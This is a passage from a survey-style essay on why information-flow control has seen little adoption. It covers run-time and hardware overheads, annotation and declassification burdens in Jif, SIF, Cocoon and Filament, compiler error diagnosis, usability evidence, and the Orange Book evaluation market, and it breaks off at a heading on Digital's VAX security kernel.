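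Systems such as Flume, which puts labels on ordinary operating-system processes, check a process's label only when it communicates and don't track data inside the program. Their overhead therefore depends on how often the process makes requests to the operating system, not on how much it computes. RAIN, a tool for investigating attacks, takes a similar approach to save time. It records those requests while the computer runs and does the detailed tracking later on another machine. The survey lists a slowdown of about 5% and roughly 50% more memory use. The slowdown is small, but RAIN can only show an investigator how data escaped and can't block the flow.

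Hardware can reduce the slowdown much further. In one design, a second processor follows the labels while the main one runs the program, and the two synchronise only when the program calls the operating system. Brant and colleagues report that this slowed programs by about 1% and needed about 8% more hardware. Because the second processor lags behind the main one, an attack may do some damage before it is detected. Designs that build the checks into the main processor can stop an instruction before it takes effect, but only a chip manufacturer can add such checks.

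Most of the hardware designs in the survey also follow only direct flows, so their low overheads are mostly for taint tracking. One design that tracks every flow through the processor's logic gates needed 70% more logic.

The hardware figures allow only rough comparisons. Half of the designs built into the main processor came without a performance figure, and the survey's two tables sometimes disagree. For Raksha, which combines hardware tags with software that determines how to handle them, one table lists a slowdown of 34% and the other a range from 1% to 3,000%.

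Static checking avoids the problem. *Cocoon* (Lamba, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) presents a library that uses the ordinary Rust compiler to check labels. A programmer wraps a secret value in a special type and can open it only inside a marked block, where the compiler restricts what the code may do. The wrapper is gone after compilation, and the value is represented in memory as it would be without the library.

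Lamba and colleagues modified two existing programs, a Spotify client and the Servo browser engine, to protect one secret value in each with Cocoon. Cocoon had no detectable effect on running time or memory use, but it lengthened compilation when a large part of the code handled secrets.

Cocoon also avoids much of the trouble that JLift had with exceptions. Rust has no ordinary null pointers, and Cocoon lets code that works on secrets call operations that could crash, because its guarantee doesn't cover information leaked by whether a program finishes. An attacker who sees a crash may therefore learn something about the secret.

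### Whether speed explains the lack of adoption

Speed does not seem to have been the main obstacle. If it had been, programmers should have preferred static IFC to run-time tracking. Cocoon is too recent to test this, but JFlow, the forerunner of Jif, dates from 1999, and its static checking also added little or nothing to a program's running time. Jif still found few users outside research, while programmers did use Perl's taint mode, which tracks data at run time.

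Brant and colleagues put overhead first and recommend hardware support, but their survey can't settle whether overhead is the main obstacle to adoption. They excluded methods that rely only on static analysis, so their sample of little-used tools includes the slow ones but omits the fast ones.

Slowdowns do explain why some designs saw little general use. Hardly anyone would run a database 100 times slower to find out where its data goes, and Brant and colleagues observe that many software trackers have proved best suited to malware analysis and forensics, where an analyst can wait. Overhead also helps explain why most run-time tools follow only direct flows, since labels that spread through every branch take up time and memory. This has made the weaker technique more attractive than full IFC, even to organisations willing to accept some overhead for tracking.

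Static tools add work for programmers instead of slowing the program. JLift did not slow the six functions, but someone had to review 887 alarms to find 162 leaks. Lamba and colleagues attribute the poor adoption of earlier static tools to their need for special languages and compilers. Their tool, Cocoon, needs neither, but they concede that changing the parts of a program that handle secrets may still be slow and burdensome.

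## Reports from building applications: annotations, libraries and declassification

We rely on reports from people who have built applications with these tools to learn how much work it takes to change the code that handles secrets, and which parts cause trouble. Most of the early reports are about Jif, so we start with what a Jif annotation does.

### One method before and after labelling

This Java method belongs to an imaginary email client. It prepares a reply and keeps a copy in a log.

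```
1   String reply(String body) {
2       String text = "Re: " + body;
3       log.println(text);
4       return text;
5   }
```

If the message belongs to Alice, a Jif programmer might write:

```
1   String{alice:} reply{alice:}(String{alice:} body) {
2       String text = "Re: " + body;
3       log.println(text);
4       return text;
5   }
```

Both versions leave out the code that handles exceptions. The label `{alice:}` means that Alice owns the data and nobody else may read it. On line 1, the first label covers the returned value and the last one covers the argument. The middle label, after the method's name, lets the method write only to places at least as secret as `{alice:}`, so other code may call the method inside a branch that depends on Alice's data. Line 2 needs no label because the compiler infers it.

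The labels soon affect other code. A caller that stores the reply in a field has to give that field a label at least as restrictive, and a caller that returns the reply has to label its own result. Line 3 compiles only if the programmer has declared `log` as a stream for Alice's data. Someone must also write a Jif signature for the stream's class, because the compiler can't determine from an ordinary Java class what `println` does with its argument.

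Suppose the programmer adds a line to the method to increment a public count of replies. That write breaks the limit set by the middle label, so the programmer has to lower the label to public. Every call to `reply` inside a secret branch then stops compiling. A one-line change can therefore force edits in parts of the program unrelated to counting replies.

### What the Jif builders ran into

In *From languages to systems*, Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel (2006) describe JPmail, an email client that controls who may read each message, as the first real-world application built in Jif. They found that the language could meet low-level security goals, but they needed additional tools, services and language extensions to express and enforce the application's policy. They emphasised missing tooling, rather than the number of labels, as the obstacle.

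A year later, *From Trusted to Secure* (Hicks, Rueda and colleagues, 2007) connected Jif to SELinux, a set of Linux security controls that labels files, processes and network connections. SELinux can't follow data inside a program, so it trusts programs that handle data at several levels. It trusted between 30 and 40 types of application in this way, including the tool that changes passwords and the server for remote logins. Hicks and colleagues wanted to replace that trust with a check. Their service, SIESTA, would run such a program only if a trusted Jif compiler had produced it, its policy allowed no flow that SELinux prohibited, and its declassifications were acceptable to the operating system.

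Hicks and colleagues first used Jif to rewrite the basic functions of logrotate, a utility that renames and deletes old log files. The Jif version kept the logs separate from one another and from publicly readable configuration files, and it needed no declassification. But it left out the original's features for running scripts, compressing logs and emailing them. Hicks and colleagues had given the risk of emailing a log to the wrong person as a reason not to trust the original. Their finding that no declassification was needed therefore applies to a version of logrotate that had little reason to release anything.

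Hicks and colleagues also described programming in Jif as potentially frustrating. Programmers had to deal with every possible exception, including null pointer exceptions, and found implicit flows hard to follow. Hicks and colleagues also had to write their own socket classes. SELinux needs a program to create a network socket, label it and only then connect, but Java's standard socket class didn't separate creation from connection.

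Chong, Vikram and Myers (2007) gave much more detailed counts in *SIF*. SIF is a framework for writing web applications in Jif, and they used it to build a shared calendar and a messaging system in which some messages need a reviewer's approval. They first had to extend Jif, because earlier versions fixed the set of users at compile time, while a website gains users as it runs.

They also had to change some method signatures several times. While writing a method, they discovered flows they had not considered in the design. When they called it from a new place, they sometimes found that the call itself revealed information. Null pointers, the largest source of JLift's false alarms, also caused problems for new programmers here, but testing for null before a call removes the implicit flow.

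The two applications and the user-management library they share total 4,029 lines, and 1,003 of these, about one in four, have label annotations. The builders wrote the applications for SIF, and Myers had designed JFlow, so neither old code nor inexperience explains this figure. It supports the complaint that annotating code is a burden, at least for programs that handle secrets throughout.

### Libraries without labels

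Most programs rely on libraries written without labels. Programmers can add labels to a library's code, but this is rarely practical for a large library. Otherwise, they have to write a separate description of what the library does with its inputs, or declassify the data before passing it in. With either of these alternatives, the guarantee depends on library code that the IFC tool has not checked.

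SIF used the second approach. Chong and colleagues wrote about 4,040 lines of Java for the framework and 960 lines of Jif signatures for the Java classes that applications use. The compiler checks an application against these signatures, but the running program uses the ordinary Java classes. A mistake in a signature could therefore cause the compiler to miss a leak.

SIF restricts access to some features of the standard Java web library because they were impossible to describe safely. One is the session map, where an application stores data between a user's requests. With direct access, an application could store a secret there and later retrieve it without its label. SIF applications also can't generate JavaScript while they run, though whoever deploys them can include a fixed script. Porting an existing Java website to SIF would therefore mean redesigning parts of it as well as adding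 labels.

Cocoon has a similar problem in Rust, even though it uses the ordinary compiler. Code that works on secrets may call only functions without side effects, and Lamba and colleagues had to decide by hand which standard library functions qualify. They give sorting as an example that is easy to get wrong, because a sort function calls a comparison function that the application may have supplied, and that function could have side effects. They also warn that a later version of a library could add side effects.

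For other libraries, a Cocoon programmer has to port the code or declassify the data first. The Spotify client contains 17 calls that declassify the protected key or data derived from it. Fourteen send data to a library for Spotify's web service, a library that converts data for storage, or a configuration file. Library restrictions also lengthen the code that handles a secret. A function that checks whether the key consists of 32 hexadecimal digits grew from 15 lines to 30, partly because Cocoon doesn't support the short form of the test used in the original.

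Filament automates much of this work. Its `fcall!` macro removes the labels from a function's arguments, calls the ordinary function, and gives the result the join of the arguments' labels. In Cocoon, the programmer has to put the label back by hand, and the compiler doesn't detect the omission if they forget. With Filament's macros, Ching and colleagues reduced the Spotify client's declassifications from 17 to 7 and judged the ten they removed unnecessary.

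But the libraries still receive the secret, and both systems trust them not to leak it. In one example from Ching and colleagues, the Cocoon version explicitly declassifies the configuration when writing it to a file. The Filament version does the same write through a related macro, `mcall!`, with no declassification, so a reviewer who searched the code for declassifications would miss it. Filament's lower count therefore comes partly from no longer marking places where data leaves the program.

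### What useful programs have to release

The SIF applications contain 180 annotations that lower a label to declassify or endorse data. Chong and colleagues grouped these into 39 decisions, because releasing a record with several fields can require an annotation for each field. They then examined the reason for each one.

| Reason for the exception | Message system | Calendar | User library | Total |
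|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 11 | 12 | 3 | 26 |
| Needed by the application | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Imprecise checking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the access-control exceptions arose because Chong and colleagues chose to label everything in the database as belonging to the application, so that only code with the application's authority could use it. Each transfer between the database and a user then required an exception. They wanted the extra control, though other labels might have required fewer exceptions.

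Only one exception arose because the checker could not verify that a flow was harmless. False alarms were therefore not the main reason for exceptions in these programs. They may still have created extra work that involved no declassification, such as adding a null test to satisfy the compiler.

The applications needed 12 exceptions, which cover much more than the password check. If someone leaves the subject of a message blank, the system returns them to the form, which reveals a little about the message. When someone adds a guest to a calendar event, the guest can then read its details. Better analysis can't remove such releases, because the software needs them to work as intended.

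Each declassification needs its own argument for why it is safe. The calendar gives every new event an identifier, which could reveal the order in which people created events. Chong and colleagues considered its release safe because the program picks identifiers at random. The Spotify client releases an error message when the key has the wrong format, and Lamba and colleagues argued that this gives an attacker nothing to exploit. The message can also reveal the rejected key's length. This is probably harmless, but a reviewer has to read the code to find out.

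JPmail had to make larger releases. Its first version sent encrypted messages over public networks, and each encrypted message counted as a release because the program had computed it from secret text. The version for SELinux replaced this encryption with labeled network connections, which made the code much simpler but meant relying on the mail servers' operating systems to protect the messages. Hicks and colleagues still needed declassification because users typed replies to secret and public emails in the same window, so the program had to lower the label of any reply to a public email.

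When Ching and colleagues rewrote JPmail in Rust, they used 12 declassifications, mostly where the program communicates over the network. A reviewer can easily read 12 calls, but the count is a poor measure of how much the guarantee still covers, since a single call can release every message a user sends.

The Servo browser engine is a clearer example. The Cocoon version contains only one declassification, inside a function for reading web responses. Lamba and colleagues changed dozens of places in the code to use this function. It checks whether the browser's same-origin policy allows a script to read the response, and if so returns the contents as an ordinary unlabeled value, which Cocoon no longer tracks. Cocoon usefully prevents programmers from bypassing the check by accident, but once the response passes, the protection is closer to access control than to IFC.

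Restrictions on declassification can keep exceptions from making the guarantee meaningless. Jif lets code lower a label only with the authority of the data's owner. Version 3.0, which SIF uses, also enforces "robust declassification", which prevents users from influencing what the program releases to them or whether it releases anything. JPmail required a separate policy file to name each permitted declassifier and the flow it could be used for. An administrator could then reject a program that relied on weak encryption without reading all of its code. These rules narrow what a reviewer has to check, but someone still has to decide whether the permitted releases are acceptable.

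### Smaller counts in Rust

The reported annotation counts are far lower for the Rust systems than for SIF. The table compares the SIF applications with the programs that Ching and colleagues rewrote using Filament, leaving out a calendar example of only 36 lines. Its last column counts individual annotations or calls, so the SIF figures add up to 180, not 39.

| Program | Tool | Lines of code | Lines with labels | Exceptions in the code |
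|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message system | SIF | 1,325 | 277 (21%) | 76 |
| Calendar | SIF | 1,779 | 443 (25%) | 73 |
| User library | SIF | 925 | 283 (31%) | 31 |
| JPmail | Filament | 2,006 | 199 (10%) | 12 |
| Battleship game | Filament | 293 | 16 (5%) | 2 |
| Spotify client | Filament | 10,966 | 36 (0.3%) | 7 |
| Servo | Filament | 327,160 | 61 (0.02%) | 1 |

JPmail is the fairest comparison with SIF, because it treats passwords, private keys and the contents of emails as secret. Ching and colleagues found it the most heavily annotated of their programs, yet its share of lines with labels was less than half of SIF's. Rust's type inference probably explains some of the difference. The applications differ, though, and SIF's labels also cover trust as well as secrecy and can name people who join while the program is running.

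Filament and Cocoon both fix their labels at compile time. The later *Carapace*, which Beardsley, Xiong and colleagues presented at SPLASH (2025), a conference on programming languages, adds labels that change at run time and covers trust as well as secrecy. They tested it on three real applications with more comprehensive policies and reported that these needed "relatively few changes". They also called Cocoon's case studies limited, although three of the four researchers, Beardsley, Lamba and Bond, had helped to build Cocoon.

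*Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) extends Filament to policies that change while a program runs. Its prototype doesn't yet let programmers define their own security events or nest one changing label inside another. The burdens reported for Cocoon and Filament are therefore small partly because the tools are better and partly because the policies are simpler.

### Reusing the logs that programs already write

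Some researchers have tried to avoid changing the application at all. In *Transparent DIFC*, Liu, Kandikuppa and Bates (2022) argue that "decentralized" IFC, in which applications define their own labels, has not been adopted because rewriting programs takes too much work. They noticed that many servers already record which user they are serving. For example, when a user logs in to the file server ProFTPD, the server logs the username and the ID of the process handling the connection.

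Their system, T-DIFC, runs inside the Linux kernel and watches for such messages. Under an 11-line policy for ProFTPD, it finds the username and process number in each login message and labels that process with the username. Files the process writes get the same label. The policy also allows a process only one user's label at a time, so a process working for Alice can't read a file labeled as Bob's. No one has to change the server's code.

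Liu and colleagues examined 16 popular programs and found usable log messages in all but one. They had planned to use the most popular Ubuntu packages, but most of these were simple utilities that keep few logs, so they chose programs more likely to serve several users. For five of the 16, including both wikis and all three databases, they could write only part of a useful policy. Some programs logged enough detail only with a debugging mode switched on.

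T-DIFC avoids annotations by relying more on the application, which must log events correctly. It tracks data between processes and files, but not inside the program. An attacker who took over the server could write false log entries, so Liu and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. A developer who reworded a log message could also stop the policy from matching it.

Declassification is also still needed. A process should have no labels when it sends data over the network, but there may be no log message to mark when a release is appropriate. T-DIFC therefore lets a policy permit network writes from any process that has few enough labels and the right to remove them. This keeps the server working, but nobody reviews each place where data leaves. T-DIFC may suit an administrator who wants to keep users' files apart on an existing server, but it can't show that the server's own code handles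 users' data correctly.

### Whether small ports tell us about large codebases

The Servo port is good evidence that programmers can add IFC to part of a large program without labelling the rest. Lamba and colleagues inserted 77 lines and deleted 44 in a codebase of almost 400,000 lines by their count. This answers the objection that programmers must convert a whole program before they get any benefit. The policy covered only the body of a web response, so the port doesn't show how much work it would take to protect all the sensitive data in a browser.

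Going by the counts in the Filament table, a million-line program would contain about 6,000 declassifications at JPmail's rate, about 640 at the Spotify client's rate, and three at Servo's. The number depends on how many kinds of secrets a program protects and how far they travel through the code, so the program's length is a poor guide. If a company wanted to control the use of personal data across all its services, its code might resemble JPmail more than Servo.

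The people who did this work also knew the tools unusually well, and usually chose both the program and the policy. Ching and colleagues reduced one source of bias by reusing applications that other researchers had chosen, but this limits the evidence to a small set of programs. Researchers have used the Battleship game, for example, to demonstrate Jif, Cocoon, Filament and an extension of Jif. Ching and colleagues suspect that Cocoon's examples needed few unchecked operations because two were small and the other two relied on trusted libraries. They expect larger applications to need more.

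Line counts are a rough measure of effort. Lamba and colleagues made many of the edits to Servo with search and replace, which took little thought, and 55 of the changed lines were in tests. In SIF, by contrast, a method signature that the builders revised several times appears only once in the final count.

The counts also describe programs at a single moment, while a company has to keep its labels correct as hundreds of people change the code. *Paralegal* (2025) presents a lighter approach, also for Rust. Developers attach markers to parts of the code, privacy engineers write policies about the markers, and a tool checks the policies against a graph of the program's dependencies. The tool uses Rust's ownership types to model what library code does, which avoids wrapping every library. It found privacy bugs in eight real applications, including two previously unknown ones, and *Paralegal*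 reports that the markers are easy to maintain as code evolves. A stronger test for full IFC would be whether a team that had not built the tool could use it while continuing to release software.

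## Evidence about programmers: error messages and learning

Programmers who did not build an IFC tool learn its rules largely from its error messages. These messages are often misleading because label inference, which saves programmers from annotating every variable, also makes it harder for the compiler to locate their mistakes.

### Why the compiler blames the wrong line

The program below is part of Alice's email client. Its `message`, `attachment` and `archive` are all labeled Secret. The `drafts` folder should be Secret too, but the programmer has labeled it Public by mistake. `text` has no label, so the compiler must infer one.

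```
1   drafts : Public
2   text := message
3   write text to archive
4   write text to drafts
5   write attachment to drafts
```

The compiler turns each flow into a constraint, using the same ⊑ ("can flow to") as before:

| Line | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | Secret ⊑ label(text) |
| 3 | label(text) ⊑ Secret |
| 4 | label(text) ⊑ Public |
| 5 | Secret ⊑ Public |

If the solver takes the constraints in order and starts by assuming that `text` is Public, line 2 makes it raise the label to Secret. Line 3 still holds, but line 4 now requires a Secret value to flow to a Public place, so the compiler reports an illegal flow there. If the solver took the constraints in reverse order, the compiler would report the error on line 5. It would not report line 1 in either case, because line 1 only supplies a label that the other constraints use.

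A programmer who trusts the message might declassify `text` on line 4, then do the same to `attachment` when the compiler reports an error on line 5. The program would compile, but it would put Alice's private email in a folder that any other code is allowed to copy to the network.

*SHErrLoc* (Zhang, Myers and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case from a real Jif program. The programmer put the wrong label on line 1, and Jif reported an error on line 3. Jif's solver raises the lower limits on each unknown label and lowers the upper limits until they settle or conflict. When they conflict, Jif reports the line where the conflict surfaced, which may be far from the mistake.

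Weijers's master's thesis, *Feedback-Oriented Security Analysis* (2010), gives an example from Flow Caml. Weijers wrote a small login program, then changed the declared type of its password-checking function so that it expected password records anyone could read. The compiler reported an illegal flow from `root` to `everyone` and pointed to the line where the login function began. It did not mention the declaration he had changed or explain how the flow arose.

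Ordinary type inference can also report an error on the wrong line, but Weijers argues that the problem is worse for security labels. Programmers usually write down the types of their functions, which stops a type error from spreading far. They leave out most security labels, and most functions accept data with any label, so a wrong label can pass through many functions before it causes a conflict.

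Programmers could contain these errors by writing more labels, but that would bring back the annotation burden. A low annotation count, like those reported for the Rust systems, therefore doesn't mean a tool is easy to use.

IFC isn't necessarily easier to use without a special compiler. In a Haskell library that Weijers also examined, illegal flows show up as ordinary type errors, so the programmer has to work out that the error is about a leak. Cocoon and Filament also rely on an ordinary compiler and may have the same problem. When the operating system enforces IFC, there may be no compiler error at all, but *Manageable fine-grained information flow* still describes a "challenging programming model", in which the policy is spread over several pieces of an application.

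### Attempts to find the real mistake

One remedy is to show the programmer everything that contributed to the error. *Effective Blame for Information-Flow Violations* (King, Jaeger and colleagues, 2008) describes a checker modified to record dependencies that normally stay hidden. The solver then builds a graph of what led to the contradiction, and a final step extracts a complete but minimal explanation. For the email program, an explanation of the error on line 4 would include lines 1, 2 and 4 and leave out line 3. In the paper's experiments, a small fraction of the code was generally enough to explain and resolve an error.

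The programmer still has to decide which of the listed lines is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues say such reports are often long and hard to understand. Weijers proposed using rules of thumb to pick the most likely cause and, where possible, suggest a fix. He illustrated this with sample messages from a small language of his own.

In *Toward general diagnosis of static errors*, Zhang and Myers (2014) took a statistical approach and tested it on Jif and on OCaml, a general-purpose language with type inference. SHErrLoc, the later, extended version, assumes that most of the code is correct and looks for the simplest set of mistakes that would explain every contradiction.

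To do this, it follows the constraints from one known label to another. The email program has three such paths:

- `message` (Secret) → `text` → `archive` (Secret), which is consistent
- `message` (Secret) → `text` → `drafts` (Public), which is a contradiction
- `attachment` (Secret) → `drafts` (Public), which is a contradiction

An explanation must account for both contradictions. SHErrLoc prefers explanations that blame fewer items, and it avoids items that also lie on consistent paths, since those are probably correct. It ranks each candidate set of mistakes *E* by the score

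`C₁ × (number of items in E) + C₂ × (number of consistent paths through E)`

and the lowest score wins. Only the ratio of C₁ to C₂ affects the ranking, and a ratio of 3 worked best on the OCaml programs. With C₁ = 3 and C₂ = 1, blaming the label of `drafts` scores 3. Blaming the labels of `message` and `attachment` instead scores 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, because there are two of them and `message` also lies on the consistent path. SHErrLoc would therefore point to line 1.

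Some Jif errors come from a missing assumption rather than a wrong line of code. A Jif program can state assumptions about who trusts whom, such as that a doctor may act for a patient. If the programmer forgets to state this, the compiler rejects code that copies the patient's data to the doctor, even though every line is as intended. SHErrLoc therefore also looks for the weakest extra assumption that would make the program compile.

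Zhang and colleagues tested the Jif version on errors from FriendMap, an application that two developers built over six weeks in Fabric, an extension of Jif. One of the developers had kept 24 faulty programs and marked the real cause of each error. Nine of these programs contained many errors, because the developer commented out code while trying to locate the faults the compiler reported. After Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates and errors they could not reproduce, 16 remained.

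| Programs tested | Ordinary compiler found the error | SHErrLoc found the error |
|---|---|---|
| 336 OCaml programs by students | about 75% | 96% |
| 228 Haskell programs by students | 68% | 89% |
| 77 Haskell examples from research papers | 48% | 88% |
| 16 Fabric programs | no figure given | 69%, 88% or 94% |

The three figures in the last row come from different ways of using the tool. It found 11 of the 16 errors when it automatically ranked wrong expressions and missing assumptions together, 14 when it listed them separately, and 15 when the programmer first confirmed or rejected the suggested assumptions.

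Eleven of the 16 errors were missing assumptions, and five were wrong expressions. So in this application, errors that pointed to the wrong line were a less common problem than omissions by the programmer. But the sample is small and comes from a single project. Without a figure for the Fabric compiler, we also can't tell how much SHErrLoc improved on it.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues took existing Jif and Fabric applications and randomly deleted between one and five assumptions, producing 40 files. Twelve of the files still passed the checker, so the deleted assumptions were unnecessary. For 17 others, the tool suggested exactly what was missing, and for the remaining 11 it found a weaker assumption that was enough. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the original programmers wrote unnecessary assumptions because they had difficulty expressing their security requirements. If so, even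 programmers who could finish an application in the language struggled with its policies, and better error locations alone would not fix that.

These tests compared the tool's suggestions with the correction that somebody eventually made. None of them measured whether programmers worked faster or made fewer mistakes with the better reports. A programmer who finds the right line still has to decide whether to change a label, rearrange the code or declassify the data.

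### Few studies of people using IFC

No published experiment appears to have given programmers an IFC tool and measured how well they learn it, though researchers have come close at least twice.

Hails is a framework for building websites from mutually untrusted parts, using IFC to control what each part may do with users' data. Its builders reported that people had used it for production websites and that some users were novices. In *Security and the Average Programmer*, a two-page summary of an invited talk, Giffin, Heule and colleagues wrote that the novices had given them "invaluable insight into the obstacles" to adoption by average programmers. They didn't say what those obstacles were, how many novices took part or whether they succeeded. Still, the summary is one of the few reports to show that non-specialists used an IFC system to build something.

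A second group planned to compare IFC with a method that doesn't use labels. CPS-VO's *Understanding Developers' Reasoning about Privacy and Security* (2014), a project page on a research portal, argued that IFC had not caught on because developers had to learn about lattices of labels and remove implicit flows from their code. In the alternative the group had designed, developers divide an application into parts by function. The researchers planned to assign developers to one method or the other and compare how easily they could program with it.

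Three years later, CPS-VO's *Understanding Developers' Reasoning about Privacy and Security* (2017) still described the comparison as under way and gave no results. Its pilot study addressed a different question, whether software could infer from people's emails, files and calendars which groups they shared data with, and found that it could not yet do so accurately enough. The explanation for IFC's failure with developers motivated the project, so we shouldn't count it as a finding.

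The claim that IFC is too hard to learn therefore rests mostly on testimony from people who built IFC systems. They had watched the difficulties closely, and their complaints about implicit flows, exceptions and confusing errors are consistent. But their testimony doesn't show how long an ordinary developer would need to become competent, or how many would give up.

The lack of studies also makes it hard to judge proposals for simpler labels. Gouni and Aldrich would replace the lattice with rules about named parts of a program. For example, `flow key ->! *` forbids a cryptographic key from influencing any other variable or the function's result, and `flow key -> config` makes an exception for `config`. The more specific rule takes priority, and if two rules conflict and neither is more specific overall, the ban applies. The programmer uses the same notation for secrecy and trust, and a single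 command, `allow`, replaces both declassification and endorsement.

This would probably be easier to explain to a new user than two lattices with opposite rules, but it removes only part of what they have to learn. In the Rocket example, the programmer still had to understand implicit flows to know where the exception belonged. Gouni and Aldrich's case studies of two Rust programs show that the notation can express useful policies, but not that other programmers would find it easier.

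### What similar tools can tell us

*Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities* (Smith, Nguyen Quang Do and Murphy-Hill, 2020) studied another kind of security checker, tools that scan source code for security flaws. It evaluated four of them through structured walkthroughs and a user study. The researchers ran the tools on older versions of real software, including WordPress and OpenSSL, that contained known vulnerabilities. The tools' problems ranged from poor support for developers' workflows to interfaces that handled large numbers of results badly.

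All four tools were nevertheless in wide use. FindBugs, which one of them extends, had about 1.4 million downloads, and government agencies and hundreds of companies had adopted the commercial tool. Poor usability alone evidently doesn't prevent adoption. But downloads overstate regular use, and Smith and colleagues say developers do abandon such tools in frustration.

The comparison with IFC is also imperfect because a developer can ignore a scanner's warning and still release the software. A Jif programmer has to resolve every error before the program will compile, so a misleading message does more harm. Three of the four scanners also let developers trace how data reached the flagged line, information that the Flow Caml message lacks.

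Liquid types are closer to static IFC. They add logical conditions to ordinary types, and a compiler checks these conditions throughout the program. For example, a function can require a number greater than zero. *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 people using LiquidHaskell, the most mature implementation. Twelve were new to it and, after a short tutorial, thought aloud while completing an exercise. The other seven had used it before and discussed a project of their own.

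Gamboa and colleagues chose interviews and observation because published code doesn't show the doubts and failed attempts that preceded it. Most evidence about IFC depends on finished Jif and Rust applications, which have the same limitation.

Gamboa and colleagues identified nine barriers, several of which resemble complaints about IFC, though they caution that their counts don't measure how common or serious each barrier is. Twelve participants said they had to write their programs differently to satisfy the checker. One experienced user added a single property to a working program and found that "no single line of code works anymore". Another had to maintain substitute versions of standard library modules for the checker to use. New users who confused two kinds of variable got a cryptic error message and had to ask for help.

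One participant noticed that a program could pass the check only because its conditions were too weak. IFC has the same weakness. If a programmer forgets to label a secret, it can flow anywhere without an error.

Other barriers probably don't apply to IFC. LiquidHaskell users had to find the right logical conditions, understand an automatic theorem prover and sometimes write part of a proof themselves. Using IFC labels takes much less mathematics. But LiquidHaskell users don't have to track what a branch reveals or decide which secrets a program may release, so the study provides no evidence about how well programmers handle implicit flows and declassification.

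Three of the seven experienced users had worked on projects that used liquid types to protect private information, so they are the study's closest equivalent to former IFC users. All three had learned the tool and stopped using it. One said that current projects didn't need the extra proofs, and the other two no longer programmed in Haskell. Gamboa and colleagues list the usability barriers as additional factors. Three people are far too few to settle the question, but if confusing errors were the main obstacle, we would expect people who had already got past them to keep using the tool.

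## The market record: who asked for information-flow control and what they bought

In the 1980s the US government tried to create a market for computers that control where information goes. It defined security classes, evaluated commercial products against them, and expected customers to buy the products that passed. The higher classes required labels, so the results are evidence of who wanted label enforcement enough to pay for it.

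### What the Orange Book asked vendors to build

The armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe a panel that studied the problem for the US Air Force in 1972. The panel concluded that no existing system could do this safely, and that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year. It proposed an $8 million research programme.

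The Department of Defense published its evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists the evaluations that vendors completed each year from 1984 to 1998, which add up to 76.

| Class | What it mainly adds | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
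| B1 | Labels that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, partly by machine, that the design fits the model | 4 |

A B1 system had to check a user's clearance before opening a file and stop untrusted programs from copying classified data to places that people with lower clearances could read. This makes B1 a coarse form of IFC, with labels on whole processes and files. An early draft left the copying rule out of B1, but the final version put it back so that application programmers would face the same rules at every labeled class.

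The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), ran the evaluations. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" because they expected vendors to start there and move up as demand grew. But by 1990, vendors had completed only seven evaluations at B1 or above, compared with 12 at C2. Lipner attributes the shortage of products at B2 and above largely to limited demand from government and other customers. He adds that it was clear by 1990 that commercial customers wouldn't use mandatory labels.

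Over the whole period, 43 of the 76 evaluations were at labeled classes, so vendors could evidently build such systems. But the total counts some products several times, because vendors submitted new versions, and includes a few databases and network components. It also doesn't measure how many copies customers bought or whether they used the labels.

### Slow evaluations and awkward products

The highest classes took years to reach. The System Development Corporation began work in 1984 on Blacker, a set of devices to secure a military data network. It received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Peter Neumann, a computer security researcher at SRI, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that by the time a system passed, its vendor was already three or four versions ahead.

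There were disputes over the lower classes too. IBM expected its access-control product RACF to reach C2, but it received only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed this to its lack of protection against leftover data in new files, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. By the mid-1980s evaluators were also demanding detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which their own developers didn't use. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post about the scheme's legacy, describes a process that "took far too long".

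The labels could make a system hard to use. In an experiment with military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system based on the standard model of classified access was almost unusable. Such systems were practical only if they made exceptions for trusted programs, but these exceptions weakened the argument that the systems were secure. Application builders had the same problem with declassification.

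Labels worked better in a simpler setting. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to develop models that analysts could run on Top Secret data. It bought a version of the Multics operating system with labels added, and Lipner cites informal reports that the labels were useful there. This suggests that demand depended partly on how often users needed to move information between levels.

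Cryptosmith's 2005 *MLS Introduction* says that "multilevel" systems rarely gave even their most demanding customers the security they wanted. The available products were also slow and expensive, and some didn't suit customers' work, so weak sales don't prove that customers placed little value on controlling information.

### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a US government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The National Computer Security Center promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Since C2 doesn't require labels, an agency could comply without buying IFC.

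Lipner thinks the policy met its own goals. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, until a government customer could hardly buy an unevaluated commercial system. Vendors could also sell the same product to all their customers. Novell sought C2 for NetWare 4, its mass-market network software, and believed that Microsoft was pursuing the same kind of evaluation.

B1 evaluations also increased. Vendors completed 24 between 1991 and 1998, against 20 at C2, although Lipner warns that repeat evaluations exaggerate the growth at B1. Some vendors evidently still saw a reason to offer labels. At B2 and above, existing products completed further evaluations, but no vendor began a new one.

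Agencies often asked for more security than they bought. A person involved in the market told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which agencies then waived or weakened. The armed forces increasingly used Windows NT, whose 1996 C2 rating applied only to computers with disabled floppy drives and no network connection.

The NSA later tried to add protection to software that people already wanted. Its NetTop project ran ordinary systems inside virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. According to *Tech Trend Notes*, users were to see familiar software such as Windows, and removing the government's components should leave a normal commercial computer. *NetTop 8 Years Later* describes the aim as a model that could improve security in steps.

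### Digital's VAX security kernel

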